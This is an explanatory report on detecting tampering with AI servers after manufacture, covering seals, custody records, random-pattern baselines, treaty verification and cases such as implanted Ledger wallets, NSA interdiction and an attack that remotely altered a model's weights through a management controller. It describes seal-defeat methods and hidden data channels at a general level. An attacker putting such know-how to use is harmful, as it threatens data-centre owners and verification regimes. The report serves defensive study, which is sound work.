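# Detecting tampering with AI servers after manufacture

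## What does it mean to show that a server has not been altered?

An AI server is a computer for training and running artificial intelligence models. A large data centre holds thousands of them. Assemblers, freight companies, installers and repair technicians all handle each server between the factory and the scrapyard. Any of them could add a part, swap one, or load different firmware, the low-level code that runs a device's own chips. Tamper detection means finding such changes afterwards. Its methods include seals, custody records, enclosures with sensors, signed electronic reports from the server itself, X-ray imaging, dismantling and random inspection.

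Most of these methods are older than the AI industry. Nuclear inspectors use seals and cameras, and makers of cryptographic hardware have put secure enclosures around their chips for decades, as Petrie and Aarne note in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). AI hardware now attracts the same attention because trained models are worth stealing and researchers have begun to design international agreements on AI that would need a way to check what the chips are doing.

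A server can change after it leaves the factory without anyone tampering with it. Technicians replace failed drives, and operators update firmware. The US standards agency NIST (2022) allows for such changes by defining a delivered device as having integrity if it is genuine and all changes to it "were authorized and expected". Showing that a server is unaltered therefore requires knowing its condition at an earlier time and which later changes were authorised. Most organisations know neither, and according to NIST, they look at a device's visible state and take its history on trust.

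### The parts of the machine

Accelerators, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), do most of the arithmetic, and ordinary processors (CPUs) feed them data. In the Vera Rubin generation from the chip designer NVIDIA, each board carries two GPUs and a CPU. Two boards sit in a flat drawer called a compute tray, which slides into a rack. Each rack holds 18 compute trays, for a total of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and NVIDIA now has the rack in full production. The standard cluster has eight racks.

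The tray contains many components besides processors. GIGABYTE's *AI DLC Rack NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists up to 288 gigabytes of fast memory on each GPU, five drive bays, eight 800-gigabit-per-second network ports, two 400-gigabit-per-second ports, and a separate management port. Optical transceivers, small modules that convert electrical signals to light and back, plug into the fast network ports. The management port connects to the baseboard management controller, a small computer that lets operators supervise and restart the tray remotely. This controller has its own firmware and extensive control over the rest of the machine, which would make it an attractive target for an intruder.

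Power and cooling equipment takes up much of what is left. For the previous generation, NVIDIA's *Hardware* lists power shelves that turn alternating current into direct current at about 50 volts, a metal bus bar that carries it down the rack, pipes for liquid coolant, fans, and nine trays of switches that link the GPUs. The rack draws roughly 120 kilowatts. None of these parts computes anything for a model, but a pipe or a power cable can hide a wire or carry a signal.

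An inspector has many parts to check. The Semiconductor Industry Association and the consultancy Deloitte count more than 4,500 packaged chips in a single AI server rack (Electronics360, 2026). Those packages contain about 20,000 separate pieces of silicon, according to EMSNow's *Powering AI*.

### Where manufacture ends

A chip foundry, such as TSMC in Taiwan, etches an accelerator's design into silicon wafers. Memory makers produce the fast memory separately, and a packaging step then joins it to the chip on one base. According to the research group Epoch AI, finished chips usually go on sale weeks or months later.

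Manufacturers then assemble the server in numbered stages, and GIGABYTE explains the two most important. L6 is the bare framework of motherboard, case, power supply and cooling. L10 is the complete server, including processors, memory, drives and cards. Large cloud companies often design their own servers and hire contract manufacturers such as Quanta, Wiwynn or Foxconn to build them. *How it works* (2025), from the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, describes how the systems then go through testing, integration into racks and deployment, and how the cloud company keeps adjusting the firmware afterwards.

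Technicians then repair the server for years. A Rubin compute tray must go offline for maintenance, but NVIDIA says its modular, cable-free layout makes the work up to 18 times faster. This helps the operator, but it also lets anyone with a technician's pass get in and out quickly. At the end of the server's service, the owner resells, recycles or destroys it, and someone else may reuse its parts as spares.

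No single date marks the end of manufacture, because a server's parts are finished at different times. A memory module, for example, is complete before the tray that will hold it exists. The most practical dividing line is the end of L10, when the complete server has passed its factory test and somebody can record its condition. Tampering before that line includes hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a chip's circuit during design or fabrication, and extra chips that a corrupt worker solders to the board during assembly. Tampering after it includes implants, which are components that somebody secretly adds to a finished device, as well as drives swapped in a warehouse and new code on the management controller. The customer may think of rack integration as part of building the system, but it belongs after the line because it often happens at another site and gives new people access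 to complete servers. Every spare part also has its own manufacturing history, so the end of manufacture has to be determined separately for that part.

### Evidence, resistance and response

Engineers rarely promise a "tamper-proof" device. Smith (2011), in *Tamper Evidence*, describes the word as a favourite of marketing departments and an aspiration for engineers. Engineers instead speak of several properties that a device may have to some degree.

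Tamper evidence means that unauthorised physical access or change leaves a trace that an inspector can find. The basic example is a seal across the lid of a case, though Smith warns that such seals are often easy to defeat. Tamper resistance means that access is difficult, whether or not it leaves a trace. For example, hard resin over a circuit board slows down a person with a probe. Tamper response is an automatic reaction to tampering. The security company Thales sells boxes that protect cryptographic keys. According to Thales' *Tamper Events*, a box halts when somebody opens its case and, if its owner has chosen that policy, decommissions itself. For AI chips, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes enclosures that could delete keys and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on a breach. Petrie and Aarne consider capacitors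 that would burn out the chip with a surge of voltage.

Tamper evidence reveals tampering but does not prevent it. An enclosure that only has to show damage is easier to engineer because it probably doesn't need a battery or a self-destruct mechanism, as Petrie and Aarne observe. But an inspector has to examine it in person and know what an untouched unit looks like.

One way to check whether a server has been altered is to compare it with a reference, a sample or design record that the parties accept as correct. An inspector might X-ray a network card and compare the image with one of a card accepted as genuine. Checks for counterfeit electronics already work this way. If one factory altered both cards in the same way, though, the images will match and the comparison will not reveal the change.

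A baseline record is taken from the same unit that is being inspected, at a known earlier time. Naci Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, gives an example in MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026). The maker sets the electronics in transparent resin full of reflective particles, and the auditing body records where every particle lies. Anyone who cuts into the resin and refills the hole will struggle to put the particles back where they were.

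A physically unclonable function (PUF) also relies on random variation in a material, but measures the variation to produce a secret key. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting a conductive mesh inside the wall of an enclosure. A circuit measures the electrical properties of the mesh, which differ slightly between enclosures, and computes the key from them. Drilling through the wall changes the measurements, so the circuit can no longer produce the key. Without the key, the device cannot sign an attestation, which is an electronic statement about its identity and the software it runs, and the missing signature reveals the intrusion.

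### The buyer and the verifier

Suppose a company has ordered a hundred racks of servers and worries that someone will tamper with them in transit. The suspect is an outsider, such as a thief, a bribed warehouse worker, or an intelligence service that practises interdiction (intercepting a shipment to alter the goods before they reach the buyer). The company would want to find counterfeit parts, firmware that gives outsiders access, and above all any implant that could copy out model weights, customer data or keys. It is well placed to inspect the servers because it owns them, may open as many as it likes, can ask the maker for records, and can post its own guards once the racks are in place.

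In an agreement between rival states, the party suspected of tampering with a server is its owner. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call the two parties the Prover, who tries to demonstrate that it is keeping the agreement, and the Verifier, who judges this from the available information. Cankaya assumes the harshest version of this situation in a working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, where the prover is a government working with all its domestic companies. Such a prover employs the technicians, controls the building, and can have unsupervised access to the machines for months.

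The verifier ultimately wants to detect hidden computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into checking that declared uses of large AI clusters are what the owner says they are and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Physical tampering matters because it can enable either kind of cheating. If the verifier has installed network taps, devices that intercept the traffic on a cable, the prover might add a second optical fibre, an antenna or an ultrasonic transmitter to carry data around them. An undeclared hard drive could preserve data through a scheduled memory wipe. The prover might also move accelerators away from the declared site, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors count the chips and install cameras.

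A treaty verifier can tolerate missing some implants that a buyer cannot. At 5 kilobits per second, smuggling out a model of 70 billion parameters at one byte each would take more than three years, according to the MIRI post, and Cankaya proposes tolerating hidden channels of about that capacity. But the same channel could leak a 256-bit cryptographic key in about a twentieth of a second, which could ruin a company whose keys protect everything else.

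Cankaya assumes that the verifier is also a hostile state, one that wants to use inspections to steal weights, code and training data. Each side therefore has reason to examine the other's equipment, and the prover has a legitimate reason to refuse the most thorough searches. An honest prover and a cheating one may give the same reason for not letting an inspector take a server away.

### An opponent who must not be caught

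Against a state with that much control, tamper detection looks hopeless if it has to work every time. The case for it rests on an idea from cryptography, the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, described this adversary for calculations that several parties carry out together without trusting one another. Earlier work had mostly assumed either participants who follow the rules while trying to learn more than they should, or malicious ones who will do anything. Protection against the first kind is efficient but weak, while the stronger protection against the second was then very inefficient. Aumann and Lindell placed the covert adversary between the two and thought it a fair description of many business, political and diplomatic settings.

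"Security Against Covert Adversaries" defines a deterrence factor, ε, which is greater than 0 and at most 1. If a cheating strategy succeeds with probability p, the honest parties must catch it with probability at least ε × p. In one of the paper's protocols, one party prepares several scrambled versions of the agreed calculation, and the other opens all but one to check them, then uses the one that remains. A single incorrect version escapes detection only if it is the one left unopened. With three versions and each input bit split into three pieces, ε is one half, and with ten of each it is about nine tenths.

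As Aumann and Lindell stress, none of this prevents cheating from succeeding. In the strictest form of their definition, a cheater who gets caught learns nothing. They compare the weaker forms to letting a captured bank robber keep the money. Hardware inspection resembles the weaker forms, because a state whose hidden training run is discovered after six months still has whatever it trained.

Cankaya applies the idea to treaties as a rule of thumb that cheating is not worthwhile when the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If the chance is one in ten, the loss has to be more than ten times the gain. In computer security, the defender usually has to succeed every time and the attacker only once. Here the reverse is true, because a covert adversary has to get past every seal, sensor and inspector on every attempt, and a single discovery exposes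 a known signatory to the agreement. Scale also helps the verifier. Petrie and Aarne concede that some Cold War seals were apparently breakable, but think it would be hard to defeat them on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators unnoticed. The argument helps a buyer less, because an outsider may need only one implant in the right server, and may lose only the implant if it is discovered and nobody can tell who put it there.

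Even for the verifier, a single discovery is decisive only if it is convincing. A broken seal or a failed electronic check does not show whether someone tampered with the server or it malfunctioned. Cankaya worries that a cheater could blame a malfunction, while a verifier who treated every fault as a violation would soon wreck the agreement. He wants the parties to agree beforehand on an investigation procedure that ends in a finding of error or malice. Cryptographers met a related problem in their original model, where the honest party knows that somebody cheated but cannot prove it to a judge. *Calling Out Cheaters* adds a certificate that outsiders can check and that nobody can forge to frame an innocent party. Such a certificate is much harder to dispute than a photograph of a damaged enclosure.

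The prover can also rehearse an attack in secret on replicas until it works reliably. A state that has decided to leave the agreement can cut the seals openly, which is why Petrie and Aarne want tamper response as well as tamper evidence wherever the promise concerns future use of the chips.

### Two claims about what inspection can reach

In a footnote to the MIRI post, Cankaya says without argument that the resin with reflective particles "addresses tampering after, not during manufacturing." This is clearly right for a baseline record, because the particles can show whether anyone has been inside since the resin set, but not what lay under it beforehand. It is less obvious that the same limit applies to other methods. Cankaya also recommends X-rays to find departures from the official design, and thinks that destructive teardown might deter even egregious supply chain attacks. Both methods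 can compare a unit with an outside reference, so they might expose alterations made at the factory if the reference is clean.

Cankaya discusses whether any departure from an official design could escape an intelligence service, and adds in the second footnote that this is easier to verify for "standardized, portable parts (of servers etc.) than building structure". Unlike a concrete floor, a network card can be compared with thousands of others of the same model and taken elsewhere for inspection. How much this helps depends on how closely real parts match their specifications and whether the prover will let them leave the building.

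## How have devices been altered after leaving the factory?

Someone who gets hold of a finished device can add a part, replace one, change a connection, rewrite firmware, or swap a label or other identifying mark. Each kind of change leaves a different trace, so a method that detects one kind can miss another completely.

| Kind of alteration | Example in a server | Trace | Broad method that could find it |
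|---|---|---|---|
| Parts added | An implant on a circuit board, or an undeclared drive | Extra components, wiring, weight or radio signals | Opening or X-raying the unit and comparing it with a reference unit |
| Parts replaced | A doctored network card in place of the original | Different markings, solder or serial numbers, and sometimes a missing electronic key | Comparison with a baseline record, or attestation if the original part held a key |
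| Connections changed | A wire that taps or reroutes a signal | New or broken joints, moved cables, different electrical measurements | Close-up imaging and electrical tests |
| Firmware rewritten | Different code on the management controller | Different contents in a memory chip, with nothing visible outside | Attestation, or reading the memory chip directly and comparing it with the maker's version |
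| Labels or identities swapped | A real server's serial number on a dummy | A mismatch between the sticker, the electronic identity and the maker's records | Custody records, serial number checks, and running the server |

A single attack often combines several of these.

### Implants in hardware wallets

The most detailed recent evidence comes from hardware wallets, pocket-sized devices that keep the keys to cryptocurrency off the internet. When an owner sets up a Ledger wallet, its screen shows a recovery phrase of 24 words. Anyone who learns the phrase can rebuild the keys on another device and take the money without needing the wallet.

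On October 9, 2026, customers in Southeast Asia began reporting that someone had emptied their accounts. Ledger, a French company, traced the thefts it could confirm to wallets from CryptoBilis, an authorised reseller based in Malaysia. *Ledger says hardware implant in cryptocurrency wallets stole recovery phrases* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ledger worked out the method within days. A hidden implant read the recovery phrase from the data going to the screen and sent it out over a mobile network. The implant did not alter the operating system or the security chip that guards the keys.

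Mark Karpelès, who once ran the cryptocurrency exchange Mt. Gox, bought a tampered Ledger hardware wallet in Malaysia. According to Help Net Security's *Hidden implant in Ledger hardware wallets linked to $93M theft* (2026), he said that it arrived in intact shrink wrap and passed Genuine Check, Ledger's own authenticity test, because its security chip was real. He found an extra circuit board under the screen, where padding would normally sit. A counterfeit Ledger described in crypto.news' *Researcher uncovers fake Ledger Nano S modified to siphon crypto assets* contained another manufacturer's chip with its markings scraped off, and it failed the same test. An electronic check can expose a replaced part that should hold a key, but it can miss an added part because the genuine key is still in place.

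Such work can leave a lot of physical evidence, as an earlier implant shows. A buyer in Thailand noticed that the battery in a second-hand Ledger Nano X was smaller than expected, and found a green circuit board with wires and an antenna beside it. In *Reverse Engineering a Ledger Nano X Hardware Implant*, the hardware researcher Joe Grand (2026) describes an implant of this kind. It had a smaller battery to make room for the board, a fixed resistor in place of the battery's temperature sensor, and a battery gauge that always showed full. The antenna was a hand-wound coil, and a small processor monitored the connection between the security chip and the screen for the shapes of letters. An inspector could have noticed the added board, replaced battery and changed connections by comparing the device with photographs of an untouched unit, as Grand recommends. Ledger publishes pictures of the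 components in every model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Store-bought hardware crypto wallets had secret chips installed*.

Few owners had a reason to look for implants. *Who Is Planting Backdoors in Ledger Crypto Wallets?* (Zetter, 2026) describes a German buyer known as Johannes, who bought a Nano X from the electronics chain MediaMarkt in August but opened it only after the news from Asia. He found an implant, then bought another wallet from a different branch and found one there too. *Crypto devices built to foil hackers may have come with spies inside* (Ghosh, Melin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the buyer of a device from a shop at Singapore's airport saw marks on its side suggesting someone had tried to pry it open. He sent it to Karpelès, who found a connector tapping the display.

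All the totals for the stolen money are estimates from outside Ledger. Researchers who trace cryptocurrency transactions first put the losses above $86 million and then above $93 million. The analytics firm Bitquery counted about $102 million from 335 wallets in Southeast Asia, and in November it added $1.68 million from 16 wallets in Dubai and Berlin. Ledger had not confirmed a total when The Block published *Ledger expands hardware hack investigation to Germany, UAE as new cases emerge* (2026).

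Trezor, a Czech competitor, said in mid-October that there was no evidence of tampering with its devices. On October 28, a customer in Indonesia reported an extra board behind the screen of a Trezor Safe 5 he had bought from CryptoBilis in August. Trezor warned buyers before it had received the customer's device. It had already examined four other units from the same reseller and found nothing, according to The Block's *Trezor reports suspected hardware implant in Safe 5 sold by CryptoBilis* (2026). Forty-eight customers eventually contacted the company. Clubic's *Des circuits espions découverts dans des portefeuilles crypto Trezor* reports three confirmed cases, one from a laboratory examination and two from owners' photographs. None of the three owners reported a theft. Because people came forward out of worry, three in 48 is weak evidence of how common the implants were.

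The Indonesian customer had noticed a difference in weight, but Trezor advises owners against weighing or opening their wallets. Small differences can have innocent causes, and Help Net Security's *Trezor warns some of its wallets may hide a seed-stealing implant* (2026) reports that users have no reliable way to inspect a device. In November Trezor released firmware that it says stops the known implants from capturing the phrase. The update does not remove an implant, and it cannot protect a phrase that the attackers already have.

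### Where the wallet implants went in

Ledger blames an organised criminal group that acquired genuine devices, fitted the extra hardware and put the devices back into reseller channels. It says no confirmed case involves a wallet bought from its own website. In October it reminded resellers to buy only from approved sources and never to restock returned goods, which suggests that the altered devices may have reached resellers through unapproved suppliers or customer returns.

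The German cases are hard to explain as ordinary returns. A MediaMarkt employee told Johannes that his wallets were new and that returned ones go back to Ledger. Tom's Hardware reports that stock information linked at least one of them to Aqipa, a distributor that serves all of Europe. Johannes concluded that someone had compromised Ledger's supply chain. The stock information makes it more plausible that the device was altered before it reached the shop, but it does not show where.

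Karpelès observed that early implants were handmade, while later ones looked manufactured to order. Coin Insider's *Karpelès Links Ledger and Trezor Implants to Possible Attacker* reports that by December he thought three main variants might come from one attacker or from related groups. Neither Ledger nor Trezor has confirmed this, and investigators have not publicly identified the workshop or the people behind it. The evidence indicates that someone altered the devices after Ledger dispatched them and before they were sold, but it does not show which warehouse or shipment was involved.

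### Interdiction by the National Security Agency

Intelligence services have also altered equipment in transit. An internal document from the US National Security Agency (NSA), dated June 2010, describes how its staff did this. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked the document, and the journalist Glenn Greenwald published it in *No Place to Hide* (2014). Agency staff intercepted servers, routers and other network equipment on their way to surveillance targets, took them to a secret location and installed "beacon implants", which contact their controllers over a network. They then repackaged the equipment and sent it on. Photographs in the document show people opening a box with the logo of Cisco, a maker of network equipment. In one case, a beacon made contact after several months and gave the agency a way into the target's network.

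In December 2013, *Der Spiegel* published a catalogue of NSA tools that included some for particular servers. DEITYBOUNCE altered the start-up firmware of Dell PowerEdge machines, while GODSURGE worked through a device attached to the motherboard. A photograph of the motherboard could reveal the added device but not the altered firmware, so the two would require different inspections.

These are the agency's own papers, so they are much stronger evidence than an outsider's suspicion, but they do not show how many shipments the agency altered or how often a buyer noticed. Cisco later began sending some sensitive orders to unrelated addresses to make it harder for an interceptor to tell which customer a box was for. This might protect a buyer of a few routers, but it would do little for a buyer of several hundred AI racks, whose size and destination are difficult to hide.

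### The Supermicro allegation

In October 2018, Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley alleged in *The Big Hack*, a *Bloomberg Businessweek* article, that Chinese military operatives had arranged for factories in China to add a chip about the size of a grain of rice to motherboards from the American server maker Supermicro. The article, which relied on unnamed sources, said the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon.

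Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's account. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials by Apple and Amazon. In December 2018 Supermicro announced that an outside investigations firm had tested a sample of its boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer set of allegations in 2021, which Supermicro also rejected.

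Neither article came with an altered board that independent engineers could examine, and the allegation remains unproven. The clean sample does not disprove it, since a targeted attack might affect only a few boards. But after such specific and public accusations, the lack of an altered board counts against the story. The wallet case quickly became convincing because several people opened devices and published pictures of the insides.

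According to the article, the chip went onto the board during manufacture, so a baseline record of the finished server would not have exposed it.

### Relabelled and dummy servers

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, which gives smugglers a reason to disguise them. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a set of cases in Texas, including guilty pleas by a company and its owner in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA H100 and H200 GPUs. According to prosecutors, people in American warehouses replaced NVIDIA's labels with ones that said SANDKYAN, apparently a made-up company. Shipping papers described the goods as ordinary computer parts.

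A New York indictment from March 2026 charged three people connected with Supermicro, including one of its founders, with diverting AI servers to China. Prosecutors alleged that the group set out non-working replicas to satisfy checks after the real servers had gone. Any treaty verifier would have to expect such a trick. Replicas could fool an inspector who only counts cases and reads stickers. It would be much harder to fool one who switches on or opens a few machines chosen at random.

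A prover could also change what a genuine accelerator can do. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* describes a card that NVIDIA sold for cryptocurrency mining with most of its memory and some of its computing units disabled. A researcher known as Kate altered supposedly permanent settings in the chip, which raised the card's usable memory from 8 to 80 gigabytes and brought it close to NVIDIA's A100 data-centre accelerator. The claim that it is faster than an A100 rests on a single benchmark, but an inspector who added up computing power from model names would still have underestimated this card. The changed settings and extra usable memory would reveal the alteration, even if the sticker and serial number were genuine.

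### Changes that leave no physical trace

In October 2026 the security firm Eclypsium demonstrated an attack on an AI server that required no change to its parts. The researchers remotely changed a model's weights while the model was in the machine's memory, CNN reported in an article carried by Scripps News. They greatly increased one model's estimate of the probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a model's output advised a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

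The attacker needs network access to either the baseboard management controller or a data processing unit (DPU), a separate computer that handles networking and other support work for the server. Certain protections must also be off. The attacker can then read and change the server's memory in less than a minute. Eclypsium used an NVIDIA platform, and NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protections block them. Two outside specialists found the results credible, and one considered the attack fundamentally the same as older ones that exploit direct access to memory.

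Physical checks such as seals, X-rays and dismantling would not detect such an attack, because it leaves every component and connection unchanged. The changed weights also disappear when the server loses power or loads a fresh copy of the model. Network logs might show that someone used the management component, if the operator kept them and the attacker could not erase them.

An inspector can look for rewritten firmware because the new code stays in a memory chip. Earlier in 2026, Eclypsium's Stas Lyakhov replaced the start-up code of an NVIDIA DPU and used the DPU to attack the memory of its host server, as he describes in *Bootkit in front of a bootkit*. The security firm Binarly found flaws in Supermicro management controllers that let an attacker install malicious firmware, which its researchers say can survive when an operator wipes a server and sets it up again. Someone with brief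 physical access could also prepare a server for later remote attacks, for instance by rewriting the management controller's firmware in a warehouse. An inspection might detect that preparation, even though it could not detect the later change to memory.

### From a wallet to a server

A wallet was an unusually easy target for a small implant. It sent its most valuable secret to its screen as 24 ordinary words, over a connection slow enough for a cheap processor to read. The processor that Grand examined had only 8 kilobytes of working memory, which is enough to recognise letters, but such a chip could not keep up with the traffic on a server's 800-gigabit network port or copy a large model from a GPU. A similar implant on a server would more plausibly be used to steal a password or key from one of the slower management connections. It might not need a mobile network either, because the server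 already has its own network connections.

Some of the clues found in the wallets would also be missing from a server. A wallet has almost no spare room, so the attackers had to shrink a battery or remove padding, and at least one owner noticed the weight. A compute tray weighs far more and contains many more parts, so a few extra grams would not help an inspector detect tampering. However, the owner of a data centre, unlike a person with one wallet, can afford equipment and trained staff and has many identical trays to compare.

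The weakness of the authenticity test does apply to AI servers, since a genuine GPU can prove its identity correctly while an implant sits beside it on the board. Careful buying did not guarantee a clean device either, because the later wallet implants came through authorised shops. Even a case designed to reveal tampering may not always do so. Grand had pointed to the sealed one-piece body of Ledger's newer Nano Gen5 as a tamper-evident feature, but in November Ledger identified a tampered Gen5 in Southeast Asia. Its published account did not say whether the body showed damage.

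The wallet cases also give less reason to expect that one discovery will stop an attacker. In March 2026, Grand told Ledger about an implant in a Nano X that a customer had bought the previous August, but the large thefts came seven months after his warning. Because the attackers were anonymous, the discovery had far smaller consequences for them than it would for a known signatory to a treaty.

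## How do seals and custody records show that a server was left alone?

The tampered wallet that Karpelès bought in Malaysia came in intact shrink wrap, a very simple seal. Shrink wrap is weak evidence because an attacker can replace it with a new piece that looks much like the original. Johnston and Garcia explain in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals* that an effective seal needs a unique feature, such as a serial number, so that an attacker cannot easily substitute a duplicate.

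A seal leaves evidence of entry for someone who looks later, so it is useless if nobody looks. It does not delay an intruder, as a lock does, or call for help during the break-in, as a burglar alarm does. The physicist Roger Johnston led a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, that spent years finding ways around seals. *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) defines defeating a seal as opening and reclosing it, or replacing it with a copy, without anyone noticing. Cutting a seal off does not count, because the next inspector will see that it is gone.

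### Applying and checking a seal

Before sealing a compute tray, an inspector checks that it matches its baseline record, because a seal also preserves any implant already inside. The inspector then fixes the seal across a joint that must be opened to reach the circuit boards, photographs it, and notes its serial number and any distinctive marks. The inspector must store this record where the tray's holder cannot alter it. Months or years later, an inspector examines the seal and the metal around it, retakes the photographs, and compares them with the originals. The inspector then accepts the seal, rejects it, or asks for a closer examination.

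Even a perfect result shows only that nobody opened the sealed joint. A seal across the lid does not protect the network ports, because they have to stay accessible while the tray is working. The seal also cannot reveal new firmware that arrived over the network.

How well a seal reveals tampering also depends on how people handle it before and after the inspector applies it. *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2005) calls this the use protocol, which includes buying, storing and disposing of seals and training the people who check them. An attacker might put a hidden defect in a seal while it is in a storeroom, or collect used seals from the rubbish for parts.

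Adhesive labels are the most convenient seals for electronics because they need no holes or hasps, but they are also easy to lift and reuse. According to *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals* (Johnston, 2006), the adhesive takes at least 48 hours to bond fully, and a label is especially easy to remove in the first minutes or hours. A tray shipped from the factory on the day it is labeled is therefore poorly protected at the start of its journey. An attacker can also treat the surface beforehand so that the label never sticks properly, so Johnston tells installers to feel the metal and clean it. At inspection, he recommends smelling for solvents, comparing the installed label side by side with an unused one, and watching closely how the label behaves as it comes off.

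His most powerful tool for checking labels is a blink comparator, which switches quickly between before and after photographs so that anything that has moved seems to jump. He considers adhesive labels checked without such a comparison useful in only a few situations, such as against an adversary under eight years old, or in a nuclear treaty where checking the seals is really an excuse to get observers into the building.

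### Seals in nuclear inspection

To apply a loop seal, an inspector threads a wire or an optical fibre through the parts that must stay closed and locks its ends into a small body. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses, has relied on a metal version since the 1960s. The IAEA's *Small device big effect* describes how this seal's copper cap snaps onto a base and traps the ends of a multistranded wire. The cap and base have unique markings on their inside surfaces, where an attacker cannot see them without opening the seal. To check a seal, the inspector examines the wire and the container, cuts the wire, and takes the pieces to the agency's headquarters in Vienna. In 2021, the IAEA verified more than 17,000 of its passive seals, which need no power.

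This procedure is thorough but slow, since the inspector has left the site by the time headquarters can confirm that the seal was genuine. The IAEA has developed a replacement that inspectors can check on site with a handheld reader. It is made of aluminium and polycarbonate, with a unique pattern etched on its surface, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In August 2025 the IAEA reported that the new seal was gradually replacing the old one. The agency had also begun to replace its main electronic seal with a newer model, which was in use at eight facilities in four countries.

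Data centres would benefit even more from checking seals on site. If inspectors had to cut the seal off every tray and take it away for examination, they would have to reseal each tray before knowing whether someone had already opened it.

### Matching a random pattern

A serial number is easy to copy. In one demonstration, Johnston's team obtained seals of the same type as the one on a strongbox, removed their numbers, and stamped on the number they needed. A random pattern, such as the reflective particles in Cankaya's resin, is much harder to reproduce. The pattern has to form by chance, and the verifier has to record it before the prover is alone with the item.

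Two photographs of the same resin are never identical, because the camera moves slightly and the surface picks up dust and scratches. Software lines the images up using fixed points, such as the corners of the part, and corrects for distance and angle. It then reduces each image to a list of features, such as whether each small cell is brighter than its neighbour, and counts how many differ. Reflective particles shine only from certain angles, so the inspector has to reproduce the original lighting. Photographs under several lights also make forgery harder, since a flat print of the pattern would not glint the same way.

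The verifier must choose how many differences to tolerate. Suppose the software compares 100 independent features. Each has a one in four chance of differing from its original reading on a genuine but worn seal, and a one in two chance on a substitute with an unrelated pattern. The binomial distribution gives the following error rates.

| Reject the seal if | Genuine worn seals rejected | Substitutes accepted |
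|---|---|---|
| More than 25 features differ | About 45 in 100 | About 3 in 10 million |
| More than 30 features differ | About 10 in 100 | About 4 in 100,000 |
| More than 35 features differ | About 1 in 100 | About 2 in 1,000 |

A stricter limit catches more substitutes but produces more false alarms against honest owners. A data centre with 100,000 of NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs has 25,000 compute trays, so even the most lenient limit in the table would produce more than 200 false alarms in a full inspection if every seal were that worn. Using more features reduces both types of error. With 400 features and a limit of 150 differences, each error rate falls below one in a million. A photograph of resin can supply many features, but neighbouring cells are not fully independent, so the real gain is smaller.

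These figures apply to an attacker who replaces the whole pattern. An attacker who drills a narrow hole and refills it might disturb only two or three features in 100, and the total would still look normal. The software therefore also has to check each small area for clusters of differences, which requires many more comparisons and creates more chances for a false alarm.

Human inspectors face the same trade-off, and they do not always set the limit sensibly. Johnston's team made counterfeit impressions of ancient clay seals and asked volunteers to pick them out. The volunteers were wrong nearly a third of the time. They called far too many impressions fake, even though the team had told them that only a small minority were. Attackers can also exploit false alarms. Johnston and Garcia give the example of burglars who shake a bank's windows every night until the police stop coming. Similarly,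 a prover could scuff hundreds of seals, seemingly by accident, until the verifier relaxed the limit.

### How easily people have defeated seals

The Los Alamos team defeated every seal in its early, smaller studies, including all 94 in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia). By 2006 it had examined 244 designs in detail, 46 of which were in use for nuclear safeguards somewhere in the world, and had found a way to defeat each one with basic tools and skills. The average attack took 1.4 minutes and the median attack 43 seconds. *Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) notes that these times include only work at the container, not preparation elsewhere. The median time to devise a successful attack was 12 minutes, though becoming proficient often took much longer. Tools and supplies for the first attack cost a median of $5, and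 repeating it usually cost less than ten cents.

Expensive seals did little better, with each extra dollar in price adding about 0.3 seconds to the time needed to defeat them. Electronic seals gave attackers more parts to tamper with, and inspectors tended to trust the electronic reader even when the seal had obvious physical damage. The team also asked 72 tamper-detection experts at a conference to identify which food and drug packages had been opened. An undergraduate had done the tampering quickly with ordinary materials, and the experts did no better than chance.

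Those packages were consumer goods, so that result is a poor guide to a purpose-built seal. In the larger study, sponsors rarely paid for blind trials in which working inspectors had to find the attacked seals among untouched ones, according to Johnston and Garcia. Many of the defeats therefore rest on the team's own judgement of what an inspector would miss. The team was experienced and the attacks were simple, so the broad finding is credible, but the results do not show how likely a particular inspector is to catch a particular attack. The 2006 results also predate the IAEA's new seal.

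The team graded its attacks by how closely an inspector would have to look to detect them. The easiest to detect would fool an inspector who followed the usual procedure, but not one who examined the outside of the seal unusually carefully. Others would go undetected even if the inspector also looked carefully inside the seal. In an earlier set of 289 attacks on 198 designs, the team knew of no technique that would reveal about 15 percent, but some form of examination could have exposed the rest. A verifier with time, a laboratory and good reference samples should therefore do much better than a customs officer glancing at a container.

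Johnston estimates that about 60 percent of the attacks have simple and cheap countermeasures, and another 30 percent have more complicated ones. Many of these countermeasures involve procedures instead of new hardware, such as giving inspectors an unused seal for comparison. But Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002) found in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* that users almost never adopted such improvements.

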